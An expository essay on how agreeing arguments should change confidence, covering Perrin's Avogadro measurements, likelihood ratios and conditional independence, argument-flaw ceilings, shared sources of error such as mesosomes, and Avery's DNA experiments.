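# When several independent arguments for a conclusion should raise or lower confidence

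## Why agreement among arguments can be read in two ways

When different kinds of argument support the same conclusion, most people become more confident in it. A court gives more weight to two witnesses than to one, and physicists trust a measurement more when several instruments give the same result. Philosophers of science have studied this inference since the nineteenth century, and probability theory gives the conditions under which it holds. But the arguments may also agree because someone who had already settled on the conclusion went looking for them. Such a person can usually find several and will present them whether or not the conclusion is true.

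### Thirteen routes to one number

At the start of the twentieth century scientists still disagreed about whether atoms and molecules existed or were only a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to count them. The quantity that he wanted was Avogadro's number, which Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, define as the number of atoms or molecules in one mole of a substance. (A mole is a fixed amount; for oxygen gas it is 32 grams.)

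The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of colliding particles, had already produced estimates of Avogadro's number ranging from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²². Perrin (1926), in his Nobel lecture *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, recalled that these estimates had failed to convince people, partly because the calculation was simplified and partly because its hypotheses were in doubt. He thought people would be convinced if entirely different methods gave the same value.

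One of Perrin's own methods used microscopic grains of resin in water. He found that equal grains thin out with height by the same law as air, but on a far smaller scale. The density of oxygen halves with every 5 kilometres of ascent. In his most careful experiment, the concentration of grains halved with every 6 thousandths of a millimetre. If the grains obey the gas laws, the ratio of the two heights gives the ratio of the weights, so a grain, after an allowance for buoyancy, weighs roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin calculated the weight of a grain from its size and density. He used that to find the weight of an oxygen molecule, and then calculated that 32 grams of oxygen contain 68 × 10²² molecules.

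Other methods drew on phenomena that seem to have nothing to do with resin in water. These are some of the values that Perrin listed in 1926:

| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of suspended grains with height | 68 |
| Jittering of suspended grains from place to place (Brownian movement) | 64 |
| Rotation of suspended grains | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Light given off by a hot black body | 64 |
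| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 61 |
| Helium atoms from radioactive decay, counted one by one | 62 to 70 |
| Milkiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |

An earlier table, in Perrin's book *Atoms* (1913, English translation 1916), has thirteen values between 60 and 75. Perrin concluded that their agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". The modern figure is 60.2. Eleven of the thirteen values are higher, and the average of all thirteen is about 66, so the agreement was better evidence that molecules exist than of exactly how many there are.

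Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives the usual explanation of why this agreement was persuasive, which is that thirteen independent procedures would be unlikely to give the same number of molecules if there were no molecules. He thinks this leaves out that the agreement was numerical and close, that the methods relied on different theories, and that Perrin and his colleagues could explain the discordant results. One of those results came from Perrin's own laboratory. His best measurements of Brownian movement had given 69, until his collaborator René Costantin noticed that grains move more slowly near a wall. Measurements away from the walls gave 64. The wall effect had distorted this method but had no bearing on the one based on the colour of the sky.

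Perrin also pointed out that the agreement remains even if one never mentions molecules. Thirteen equations contain Avogadro's number, and eliminating it leaves twelve that relate only observable quantities. Using one of them, a physicist can predict how fast microscopic spheres will spread through water by measuring the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron. It is hard to see why this should work if there are no molecules.

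Philosophers still dispute how much the agreement contributed. Coko reports that Robert Hudson sees one very reliable method, the one with the thinning grains, against which Perrin checked the rest. Chen and Hricko hold that Perrin showed matter to consist of separate, countable particles, but did not confirm the kinetic theory, because he had used that theory to get his numbers. Coko argues instead that wrong assumptions would not have led different methods to the same value, so the agreement supports the assumptions too. Both views are partly right, because agreement supports an assumption that only one method uses but does not test an assumption that all of them share.

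### The borrowed kettle

In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Sigmund Freud tells of a man whose neighbour accused him of returning a kettle damaged. The man replied that he had returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he had never borrowed it.

Freud told the story to explain one of his own dreams. His colleague Otto had told him that a patient, whom Freud calls Irma, was still not well, and that night Freud dreamed of several explanations for her pains. Irma had refused to accept his account of her illness; the illness was organic; it came from her being a widow; Otto had given her an unsuitable injection; and the syringe was dirty. Each explanation cleared Freud of blame. He noticed that some of them excluded one another, and he traced them all to a wish not to be responsible.

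The borrower's defence has some merit because, as Freud remarked, he needs only one of the three excuses to succeed. No two of them can be true together, so their probabilities add. A judge who gave each a 10 per cent chance on other evidence would have to put the chance of innocence at 30 per cent. A lawyer who was not present may reasonably plead like this. But the borrower knows what happened to the kettle, and at least two of his three statements are false, so his word adds nothing to any other evidence.

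Perrin's values and the borrower's excuses each support a single conclusion, but their agreement has different explanations. Perrin's results would in all likelihood have scattered if there were no molecules, whereas the borrower would have said exactly the same things if he had broken the kettle. When arguments agree, it therefore matters whether they agree because the conclusion is true or because the arguer would have reached it anyway. In the second case the arguer has a *fixed conclusion*, one that he or she would have defended whatever the arguments had turned out to be. Freud's borrower reveals his by contradicting himself, but most people with a fixed conclusion are more careful, and their arguments are consistent with one another.

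### Consilience, the cable and robustness

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell named the favourable kind of agreement *consilience*, a jumping together, which occurs when an inference from one class of facts coincides with an inference from a different class. His best-known example was Newton's theory of gravity. An attraction that weakens with the square of the distance explained Kepler's third law of planetary motion, and then also explained the other two laws and the precession of the equinoxes, a slow effect of the turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, stresses that for Whewell the agreement had to be unexpected. That condition is useful here because an arguer can hardly aim for an agreement that nobody foresaw.

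In an 1868 essay, the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that reasoning in philosophy should resemble a cable rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. The fibres of a cable may be very thin, as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected.

*Robustness analysis* came from biology. Every mathematical model of an animal population contains simplifications that its makers know to be false. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give a similar result, the result probably does not depend on the simplifications; "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", as he put it. The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to measurement, observation and proof, and the term now covers any check on whether a result persists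 when the method, model or assumptions change. Researchers who use robustness analysis look for agreement on purpose, which, as Castellani notes, separates it from Whewell's surprises.

### Reasons that work alone and reasons that work together

Peirce's cable is a good picture only of arguments that Hample and Budzynska (2011), in *Convergent causal arguments in conversation*, call convergent, meaning that any one of them could be the sole support for the conclusion. Suppose someone gives you three reasons to think you have missed your train: the platform is empty, the departure board has moved on to the next train, and the guard saw yours leave. Each reason supports the conclusion without the others. If the person says instead that your train leaves at six and it is now ten past, neither premise supports the conclusion without the other.

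If a conclusion needs five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Needing a sixth premise of the same quality lowers it to about 0.53. Adding convergent arguments, which each support the conclusion separately, can instead raise confidence. Someone who hears that there are "six reasons" for a conclusion therefore has to know whether all six must be true or each is a separate argument before they can tell how the number should affect their confidence.

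Hample and Budzynska also report how people respond to a series of weak convergent arguments. Seventy-two students played US senators who opposed private ownership of handguns. Each talked with another "senator" who was working for the experimenters and had been told to use as many as possible of ten flawed arguments for the opposite view. Coders marked each reply on a five-point scale, from accepting the argument (1) through rejecting it with a refutation (4) to repairing it (5). Among the 33 students who heard at least five of the arguments, the average score fell from 3.60 for the first to 3.08 for the fifth. The result is modest, because the decline was not steady and the 53 students who heard at least four arguments showed no significant change over those four.

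The report calls the softening entirely sensible because the arguments were weak but not worthless. That may be true if one considers only the arguments. But the people who made them had orders to defend the conclusion and a list to work from, and six of the ten arguments relied on crime figures from one city, Washington. The students did not know about the list, and a listener who did would have had much less reason to soften.

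### Odds, likelihood ratios and conditional independence

A small example makes these judgments exact. A woman wants to know whether a delivery van came while she was out. Vans come on one day in five, so before she asks anyone, the odds that one came are 1 to 4. These are the *prior odds*, the probability that the conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence.

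The neighbour opposite tells her that a van came. He reports a van on 80 per cent of the days when one comes and, because he mistakes other vehicles for it, on 20 per cent of the days when none does. The *likelihood ratio* of his report is the first figure divided by the second, 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the two quantities, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a multiplication:

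new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds, a probability of 50 per cent. Then the neighbour next door, whose record is just as good, also reports a van. Multiplying by 4 again gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

That last step is correct only if the two reports have *conditional independence*. Suppose that the van did come: learning what one neighbour said must not change the probability of what the other says. Suppose that it did not come: the same must hold. In symbols, with H for the conclusion and E₁ and E₂ for the reports,

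P(E₂ | E₁ and H) = P(E₂ | H) and P(E₂ | E₁ and not-H) = P(E₂ | not-H).

The words "suppose that" are essential. Hudson (2026) explains in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* that reports of this kind are not independent in the plain sense, since both respond to the same fact. The chance that the neighbour next door will report a van is 32 per cent before anyone speaks, and it rises to 50 per cent once the neighbour opposite has reported one. Conditional independence allows this link, provided it arises only because both reports depend on whether there is a van.

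The next-door neighbour's report adds no evidence if she saw nothing and is repeating what the neighbour across the road told her. Given his report, she would say "a van came" whether or not one had, so hers has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay even. A small boy in the same street announces a van every day. He is right one day in five, but his report also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because someone whose conclusion is fixed in advance is equally likely to report it whether or not it is true.

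Hudson doubts that agreement has any special value, and one of his examples is a problem for the view that different reasons are enough to give it value. Three people in the sixteenth century believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus's arguments unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, and was persuaded. Their reasons differ and none of them is dishonest, but all three are wrong. The Sun appears to cross the sky whichever body moves, so they would very probably have held the same belief in either case. Each reason therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the three together leave the odds almost unchanged.

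### Reasons that arrive after the conclusion

Unlike the people in that example, people often start from the conclusion. Psychologists and philosophers call it *post-hoc rationalization* when someone finds reasons for a conclusion already reached on other grounds, and *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives reasons that did not cause their judgment or choice. A manager who likes a job candidate in the first minute, and then searches the application for points in the candidate's favour, is rationalizing. If she later says, and believes, that the application decided the matter, she is also confabulating. Psychologists have induced confabulation in healthy adults in experiments.

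Neither term implies that the reasons are bad. The candidate may be the best qualified applicant. But the manager's colleagues cannot treat her five good points as five independent findings in the candidate's favour, because she was looking for good points and would probably have found some in any decent application. They would learn more from knowing how many good points she would have found for the runner-up.

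The same question now arises for language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. The program usually picks each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same question can yield a different chain of thought every time, and a user can draw, or *sample*, a hundred of them. If ninety end in the same answer, that may be because the answer is correct, or because the model tends to give that answer, with reasons attached, whether or not it is correct.

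## How much independent arguments add to one another

Agreement adds the most support when the arguments are conditionally independent. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, however many arguments there are, as they did for the two neighbours who reported a van.

### Why the ratios multiply

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first. So, if the conclusion H is true,

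P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H).

With conditional independence, the last term is just P(E₂ | H). The same step works if H is false. Dividing the first result by the second gives

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H)] × [P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not-H)],

which is the likelihood ratio of the first piece of evidence times that of the second.

If three independent arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who starts at even odds moves to 3 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 27 to 1. The reader's probability rises from 50 per cent to 75, 90 and then 96 per cent. Each argument triples the odds, but the first adds 25 percentage points and the third only 6. Three such arguments can still leave a conclusion improbable if it started that way. A reader who first gave it a 1 per cent chance would end at odds of 27 to 99, or about 21 per cent.

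*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) illustrates the rule with two kinds of box. One kind holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone picks a box and draws a white ball, which is 13 times as probable with the first kind of box as with the second. If they put the ball back, shake the box and draw white again, the two draws together are 13 × 13 = 169 times as probable with the first kind. The draws are conditionally independent only because the ball was put back. Had it stayed out, a box of the second kind would have had no white balls left, so a second white ball would have proved that the box was of the first kind. Dependence can therefore make a second piece of evidence stronger or weaker than it would be alone.

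Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of an argument exactly, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when several independent arguments are combined. Base-10 logarithms make this easier to see because they turn the multiplication of ratios into the addition of weights. An argument with a ratio of 10 has a weight of 1, and one with a ratio of 100 has a weight of 2. (Peirce seems to have been the first to weigh evidence like this, in 1878.) D'Agostini imagines ten independent pieces of evidence whose weights could each be anything from 0 (worthless) to 1. The total will very probably lie between 3.2 and 6.8, which means a combined ratio of at least about 1,600. The errors would not cancel for a reader who overrates every argument on the side that he or she favours.

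### Does agreement count twice?

When two independent witnesses agree, each also becomes more believable. The legal scholar Mike Redmayne thought it a fallacy to count this as extra support. In his example, a woman reports a recovered memory of abuse, and a witness reports a recovered memory of seeing it. If the second report makes the first more valuable, the improved first report should make the second more valuable, and repeating this could raise confidence to any level. Godden (2010), in *Corroborative Evidence*, replies that agreement between independent witnesses does make each more credible, and that Redmayne's mistake was to apply the effect repeatedly.

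D'Agostini's boxes help to settle this. Suppose that both kinds of box are equally likely and that assistants, who tell the truth five times in six, report the colours. After one report of white, that report is 85 per cent likely to be true. After a second assistant reports white on the next draw, the first report is 95 per cent likely to be true, so Godden is right that credibility increases. But each report has a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, and the ratio for the two together is simply the product, about 15, so adding anything for the increase in credibility, even once, would be double counting.

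### Methods that would all have to fail

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, reached a similar result by thinking about failure. If each of n independent methods has a probability p of misleading, the probability that they all mislead is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

If each of three independent methods has a probability p = 0.1 of misleading us, all three will mislead us one time in a thousand. Wimsatt points out that a result with several independent derivations is more certain than the strongest derivation alone would make it.

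This formula is closely related to multiplying likelihood ratios. If a conclusion is false, three independent methods all support it only if all three mislead, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. If it is true and the methods always detect the truth, all three will support it. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, a factor of 10 from each method. Support from methods that often miss the truth provides weaker evidence. If each method detects a true conclusion only half the time, its ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and three of them give 125.

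Wimsatt used the formula to criticise the ideal of deriving a whole science from as few axioms as possible. Removing every redundant assumption from a theory makes the remaining derivations longer, and each extra step is another chance of error. It also removes alternative routes to a result. Wimsatt thought these alternative routes also let scientists work with theories that contain contradictions. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but in practice the damage stays local, and he suggested that it stops at results that have independent support.

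The formula soon gives probabilities that are hard to believe. If p = 0.1, ten methods would all mislead only once in ten billion times. That figure is credible only if no single mistake could affect all ten. According to NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, adding backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of a common-cause failure.

### What the likelihood ratio of an argument means

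A neighbour's report is an event, so we can easily ask how often it would happen if no van had come. This question is harder to ask about an argument. A valid argument from true premises proves its conclusion, so it may seem meaningless to ask how probable the argument would be if the conclusion were false.

D'Agostini's treatment of testimony suggests how to define the likelihood ratio of an argument. A court usually has someone's report of a bloodstain, and the report may be wrong, so the evidence is the report, not the bloodstain. Similarly, readers cannot be certain that an argument is sound, but they know that someone has found an argument of this quality and that it has survived some criticism. The argument's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable those facts are if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

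Suppose engineers want to show that an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. If the bridge is strong enough, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will find a respectable argument for it, and a 75 per cent chance that the argument will then pass an independent check. If the bridge is too weak, there is still a 60 per cent chance that they will find a respectable argument, but only a one in three chance that it will pass. The probability of finding an argument that passes is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 if the bridge is strong enough and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 if it is too weak, so such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the bridge being strong enough.

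Most of that comes from the check. Before it, the argument had a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. Two equally persuasive arguments may therefore deserve very different weight if competent critics have examined only one of them.

### Why one strong argument has a ceiling

Some arguments seem far stronger than this. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started running, some people feared it would make a black hole that could swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. But such a number is the probability of disaster if the physics behind it is right, and the chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

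Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The formula then gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

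The formula also puts a ceiling on any single argument. Take one that would prove its conclusion if it were sound, but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that nobody has noticed. If a flawed argument would leave the reader at 50 per cent, the probability of the conclusion is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error if sound raises the reader's confidence to 97.4 per cent. Reducing that chance to one in a trillion raises it only to 97.5 per cent, or odds of 39 to 1. The extra strength adds almost nothing because it exists only if the argument has no flaw. The reader would gain far more from a second argument of the same kind, provided the two are conditionally independent, because it would multiply the odds by 39 again, to about 1,500 to 1.

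A 5 per cent chance of a flaw may sound high for careful scientific work, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to take such numbers seriously. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within.
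- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of one kind of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. An influential study of an earlier American collider used about 30 steps to put one kind of catastrophic risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Even if the chance of error at each step were only one in 10,000, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the study reported. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could not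 have observed otherwise, because they can live only on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. The estimated risk was still tiny after they corrected for it.

When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument probably means that the true risk is higher than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. They also apply their reasoning to themselves and conclude that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their whole approach is wrong, the estimate should still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

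Any argument may be flawed, but further arguments can make that possibility matter less. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Mangano for using three arguments about black holes made in a collider, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. First, several physical theories imply that these black holes would decay almost at once. Second, if they did not decay, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones on Earth without harm. Those from a collider could be more dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Third, if they were stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

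D'Agostini finds the same limit in testimony. If a witness is 1/100 as likely to report evidence that does not exist as to report evidence that does, no report from that witness can have a likelihood ratio above 100, however strong the reported evidence would be if it existed.

D'Agostini compares one piece of evidence that has a likelihood ratio of ten billion with ten independent pieces that have a ratio of 10 each. If the reports of this evidence are completely reliable, the two cases are equally strong, because 10¹⁰ is ten billion. But suppose each report has a 1 in 100 chance of describing evidence that isn't there and, for simplicity, that a guilty person always leaves all of this evidence. The strong piece's ratio then falls from ten billion to about 100. Each weak piece's ratio falls only from 10 to about 9.2, and the ten together still give about four billion. D'Agostini would therefore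 rather have the ten, although others would prefer the one because weak evidence is so easy to collect. The advantage of the ten also depends on their errors being independent. If there were instead a 1 in 100 chance that one dishonest investigator had made up all ten reports, their combined ratio could not exceed about 100 either.

### The La Jolla murder

Two facts can each support a conclusion but together count against it, even when both are true and were established by unrelated methods. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) shows this with an invented murder case.

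Half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego, and half from elsewhere. The detective finds a blond hair that must be the murderer's, and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. Here are the suspects, per hundred from each group:

| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, type A | 20 | 40 |
| Blond, another blood type | 40 | 0 |
| Not blond, type A | 40 | 0 |
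| Neither | 0 | 60 |

Sixty of the hundred La Jolla suspects are blond, as are 40 of the hundred others. Evidence that the murderer is blond therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and, on its own, raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. The figures for type A blood are the same, so the blood evidence alone also gives 60 per cent. A detective who multiplied the two ratios would get 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 69 per cent.

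The right answer is 33 per cent. Twenty suspects from La Jolla are blond and have type A blood, compared with 40 from elsewhere, so the two facts together have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Type A blood is evidence for La Jolla only if the detective doesn't know the suspect's hair colour. A third of the blond suspects from La Jolla have type A blood, compared with all of the blond suspects from elsewhere. Once the detective knows the suspect is blond, the blood type therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Multiplying that by the hair's ratio of 1.5 gives the combined ratio of 0.5.

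Examining a hair and testing blood are different procedures, and an error in one would not cause an error in the other. This kind of independence is not enough in the La Jolla case, because hair colour and blood type are connected among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon suggest that the murderer might belong to a gang that chooses its members by both. Many philosophers have nonetheless taken independence of this kind to be enough.

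In their second case, the connection is physical. A nurse tells a doctor that a patient is receiving drug X, and a machine shows that the patient is also receiving drug Y. Each drug on its own improves the patient's chances, so each piece of news is good. But the drugs combine into a lethal toxin, so a doctor who learns both facts should expect the patient to die.

Stegenga and Menon state four conditions that exclude such cases:

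1. P(H | E₁) > P(H): the first piece of evidence supports the conclusion.
2. P(H | E₂) > P(H): so does the second.
3. P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H): the two are independent if the conclusion is true.
4. P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H): they are also independent if it is false.

If all four conditions hold, the two pieces of evidence together support the conclusion more than either does alone. The first two make each likelihood ratio greater than 1, and the last two justify multiplying the ratios. The La Jolla evidence meets the first two but not the last two. If the features were independent, 36 per cent of the La Jolla suspects would have both (0.6 × 0.6), but only 20 per cent do. Elsewhere, 16 per cent of suspects would have both (0.4 × 0.4), but 40 per cent do.

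The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen stated a similar condition in 1977. Godden reports that Cohen required two premises to each raise the probability of the conclusion and to be unconnected "unless through the truth of" the conclusion. For example, evidence of a suspect's motive and evidence of his opportunity strengthen each other if only his guilt would connect them.

Stegenga and Menon argue that if one says the gang made the hair and the blood dependent all along, one has changed the meaning of independence. Whether two findings are conditionally independent depends on what one uses them to prove, unlike whether two instruments rely on different physics, so one has to check again for each conclusion.

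Meeting the conditions guarantees some increase in support, but it may be very small. Two arguments with likelihood ratios of 1.01 can meet all four conditions, and together they raise confidence in the conclusion from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. Stegenga and Menon also doubt that scientists often know enough to say whether the conditions hold. The La Jolla detective could check them by counting the suspects, but nobody has a similar table for the arguments about a scientific theory.

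### Heat, rain and jogging

Researchers who study the logic of argument have met the same problem with reasons for action. More reasons usually make a stronger case. Verheij's *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* gives the example of a judge who might spare a first offender who has injured someone, but punish one who has robbed and injured someone at the same time.

Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* argues that reasons are usually, but not always, stronger together than alone. Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain. But a runner may find warm rain less unpleasant than either heat or rain alone, so the two reasons together are weaker than each by itself. Another runner may like warm rain so much that it becomes a reason to go. Prakken concludes that one cannot, in general, calculate the strength of a combination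 from the strengths of its parts.

He adds two rules for combining reasons. The first is that a combination of reasons replaces the individual reasons. Suppose the runner has not run for two days, and this outweighs heat and rain together but would not outweigh rain alone. The runner cannot stay at home "because it is raining", since that would ignore the heat. The second rule is that flawed reasons must be removed before the rest are combined. If the window is wet only because someone is cooking, rain should not enter the calculation. In the probabilistic treatment, a reason that may be flawed stays in the calculation with a lower likelihood ratio, which is more practical when nobody can tell whether it is flawed.

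Without some assumption about how reasons interact, one would have to judge every combination separately. Two reasons that may each be present or absent have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. If the ten are conditionally independent, 21 numbers are enough: the prior odds, and the probability of each reason if the conclusion is true and if it is false. People are tempted to assume independence without checking it because it requires so many fewer judgments.

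## Arguments that share a source of error

Independence often fails because several arguments rely on one doubtful step. If that step is wrong they can all go wrong together, however different they look. Three independent methods that never miss the truth, and that each mislead one time in ten, had a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance that something they share, such as a contaminated sample, makes all three support a false conclusion. The probability that they all support it becomes

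0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

and the likelihood ratio of their agreement falls from 1,000 to about 20. Adding a hundred more methods of the same kind would not take it above 20.

Stegenga and Menon call this kind of agreement *pseudorobustness*, a term they trace to Wimsatt. They illustrate it with two cases from biology, one where the conclusion was false and one where it was true.

### The mesosome

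In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists who examined *Bacillus* bacteria under the electron microscope saw folded pockets of membrane inside the cells. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes and suggested that they were organelles, working parts of the cell, found in many bacteria. His case looked strong because he had preserved the cells in several ways, had seen the pockets with both light and electron microscopes, and reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. It grew stronger when biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and tested them, and in the 1970s researchers were still trying to find out what they did. The microscopist Woutera van Iterson often saw them touching the cell's DNA, according to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a former student in her Amsterdam laboratory.

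Before looking at cells, microscopists usually treated them with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide to preserve their structure, a step called fixation. Around 1967, a colleague of van Iterson's began to use a method that didn't require fixation. As Nanninga recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, he froze the bacteria, broke them open and examined the fractured surfaces. He found no mesosomes. When he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing and breaking them in the same way, the mesosomes appeared.

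This comparison was so informative because Nanninga changed fixation, the one step that the earlier work had in common. If fixation produces the pockets, they will appear in every fixed species, under every microscope. Each new sighting in fixed cells was therefore almost equally probable whether mesosomes were organelles or damage, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Nanninga's conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility". His 1971 paper ended by advising only that "some care is needed", which he now says was milder than his real opinion. Most biologists eventually agreed that mesosomes are artefacts of preparation. Hudson, the philosopher who doubts that agreement has special value, thinks they changed their minds because they trusted one method more than the others, not because more methods agreed.

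The shared step may not explain everything Fitz-James reported, since a stain for living cells should have avoided the problem. His evidence was also not entirely consistent, and the historian Nicolas Rasmussen has argued that he put the disagreements down to differences in experimental set-up. Explaining disagreements this way is easy when most of the evidence seems to point the same way, but it discounts the results that might have exposed the shared error.

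Mesosomes can still be evidence of membrane damage. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that structures like mesosomes were frequent in bacteria treated with diaphorin, a substance that harms them, and inconspicuous in untreated bacteria. Researchers had prepared both groups for the electron microscope, so the difference suggests that diaphorin had damaged the membranes. Fixation was a shared source of error for anyone asking whether mesosomes are organelles, but it does not spoil a comparison between two groups of fixed cells.

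### Avery's six tests

Pneumococci, a kind of bacteria, come in a harmless form with a rough surface and a deadly form with a smooth one. When researchers injected mice with live rough bacteria and heat-killed smooth ones, the live bacteria became smooth and deadly. Some substance from the dead bacteria had transformed them. Since the change resembled inheritance, identifying this substance might show what genes are made of. Most biologists expected a protein, because proteins vary greatly and DNA was thought to be a repetitive molecule with only a structural role.

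In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that the substance was DNA. They had purified it and found that:

- its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those of DNA;
- enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it;
- an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it;
- it absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does;
- it moved in an electric field as DNA does;
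- its molecular weight was typical of DNA.

These six results rely on different parts of chemistry and physics. But critics pointed out that all six came from material purified in the same way, and that it might contain a little protein, since the chemical tests of the time could miss as much as 5 per cent. If that protein caused the transformation, Avery and his colleagues had described the wrong molecule. Protein-destroying enzymes had failed to stop the transformation, but this did not rule out protein, because a coating of DNA or RNA might have protected it.

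This objection weakens some of the six results more than others. The elementary composition, ultraviolet absorption, movement in an electric field and molecular weight all indicate that the purified material was mostly DNA. The critics could accept that, because material that was 95 per cent DNA would give much the same four results whether the DNA or the remaining protein was active. The experiment with the DNA-destroying enzyme did more to distinguish the two hypotheses than those four results combined, because destroying the DNA should not have stopped a protein from working unless the enzyme preparation also damaged the protein or the protein needed the DNA around it.

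Avery's conclusion was right, and biologists now accept that genes are made of DNA. The critics were also right that his six results were weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been. Readers who discover that several arguments share a doubtful step should give up the extra confidence they gained by treating the arguments as independent, but the discovery is not evidence against the conclusion itself.

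### What has to be independent

Avery's tests were independent by one common standard. Philosophers often judge independence by whether two methods use different materials or rely on different theories, which Stegenga and Menon call *ontic independence*. Measuring ultraviolet absorption and treating a substance with enzymes differ in both respects. The tests shared only the sample preparation, which is easy to overlook when comparing the tests themselves.

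It is better to ask whether the methods would be wrong for the same reasons. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, call two reports independent in *reliability* if most of the reasons why one might be unreliable do not apply to the other. We can check this by supposing that one report turned out to be worthless and asking whether we would then trust the other less. If Avery had found that the active part of his material was an impurity, he would have had to reconsider all six results.

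When two methods share an assumption, their agreement is weaker evidence only to the extent that the assumption is doubtful. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two scientific methods have entirely separate theoretical backgrounds. But if two instruments both rely on the wave theory of light, their agreement is hardly weaker evidence for it, because almost nobody thinks that theory might be wrong.

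Claveau and Grenier distinguish independence in the reliability of reports from independence in what the reports are about. Unusually warm years on the Canadian prairies and in Eastern Europe are different consequences of climate change, but El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, could produce both, even if every thermometer is accurate. These reports are independent in reliability, but the facts they report have another possible common cause, as hair colour and blood type did in the La Jolla murder.

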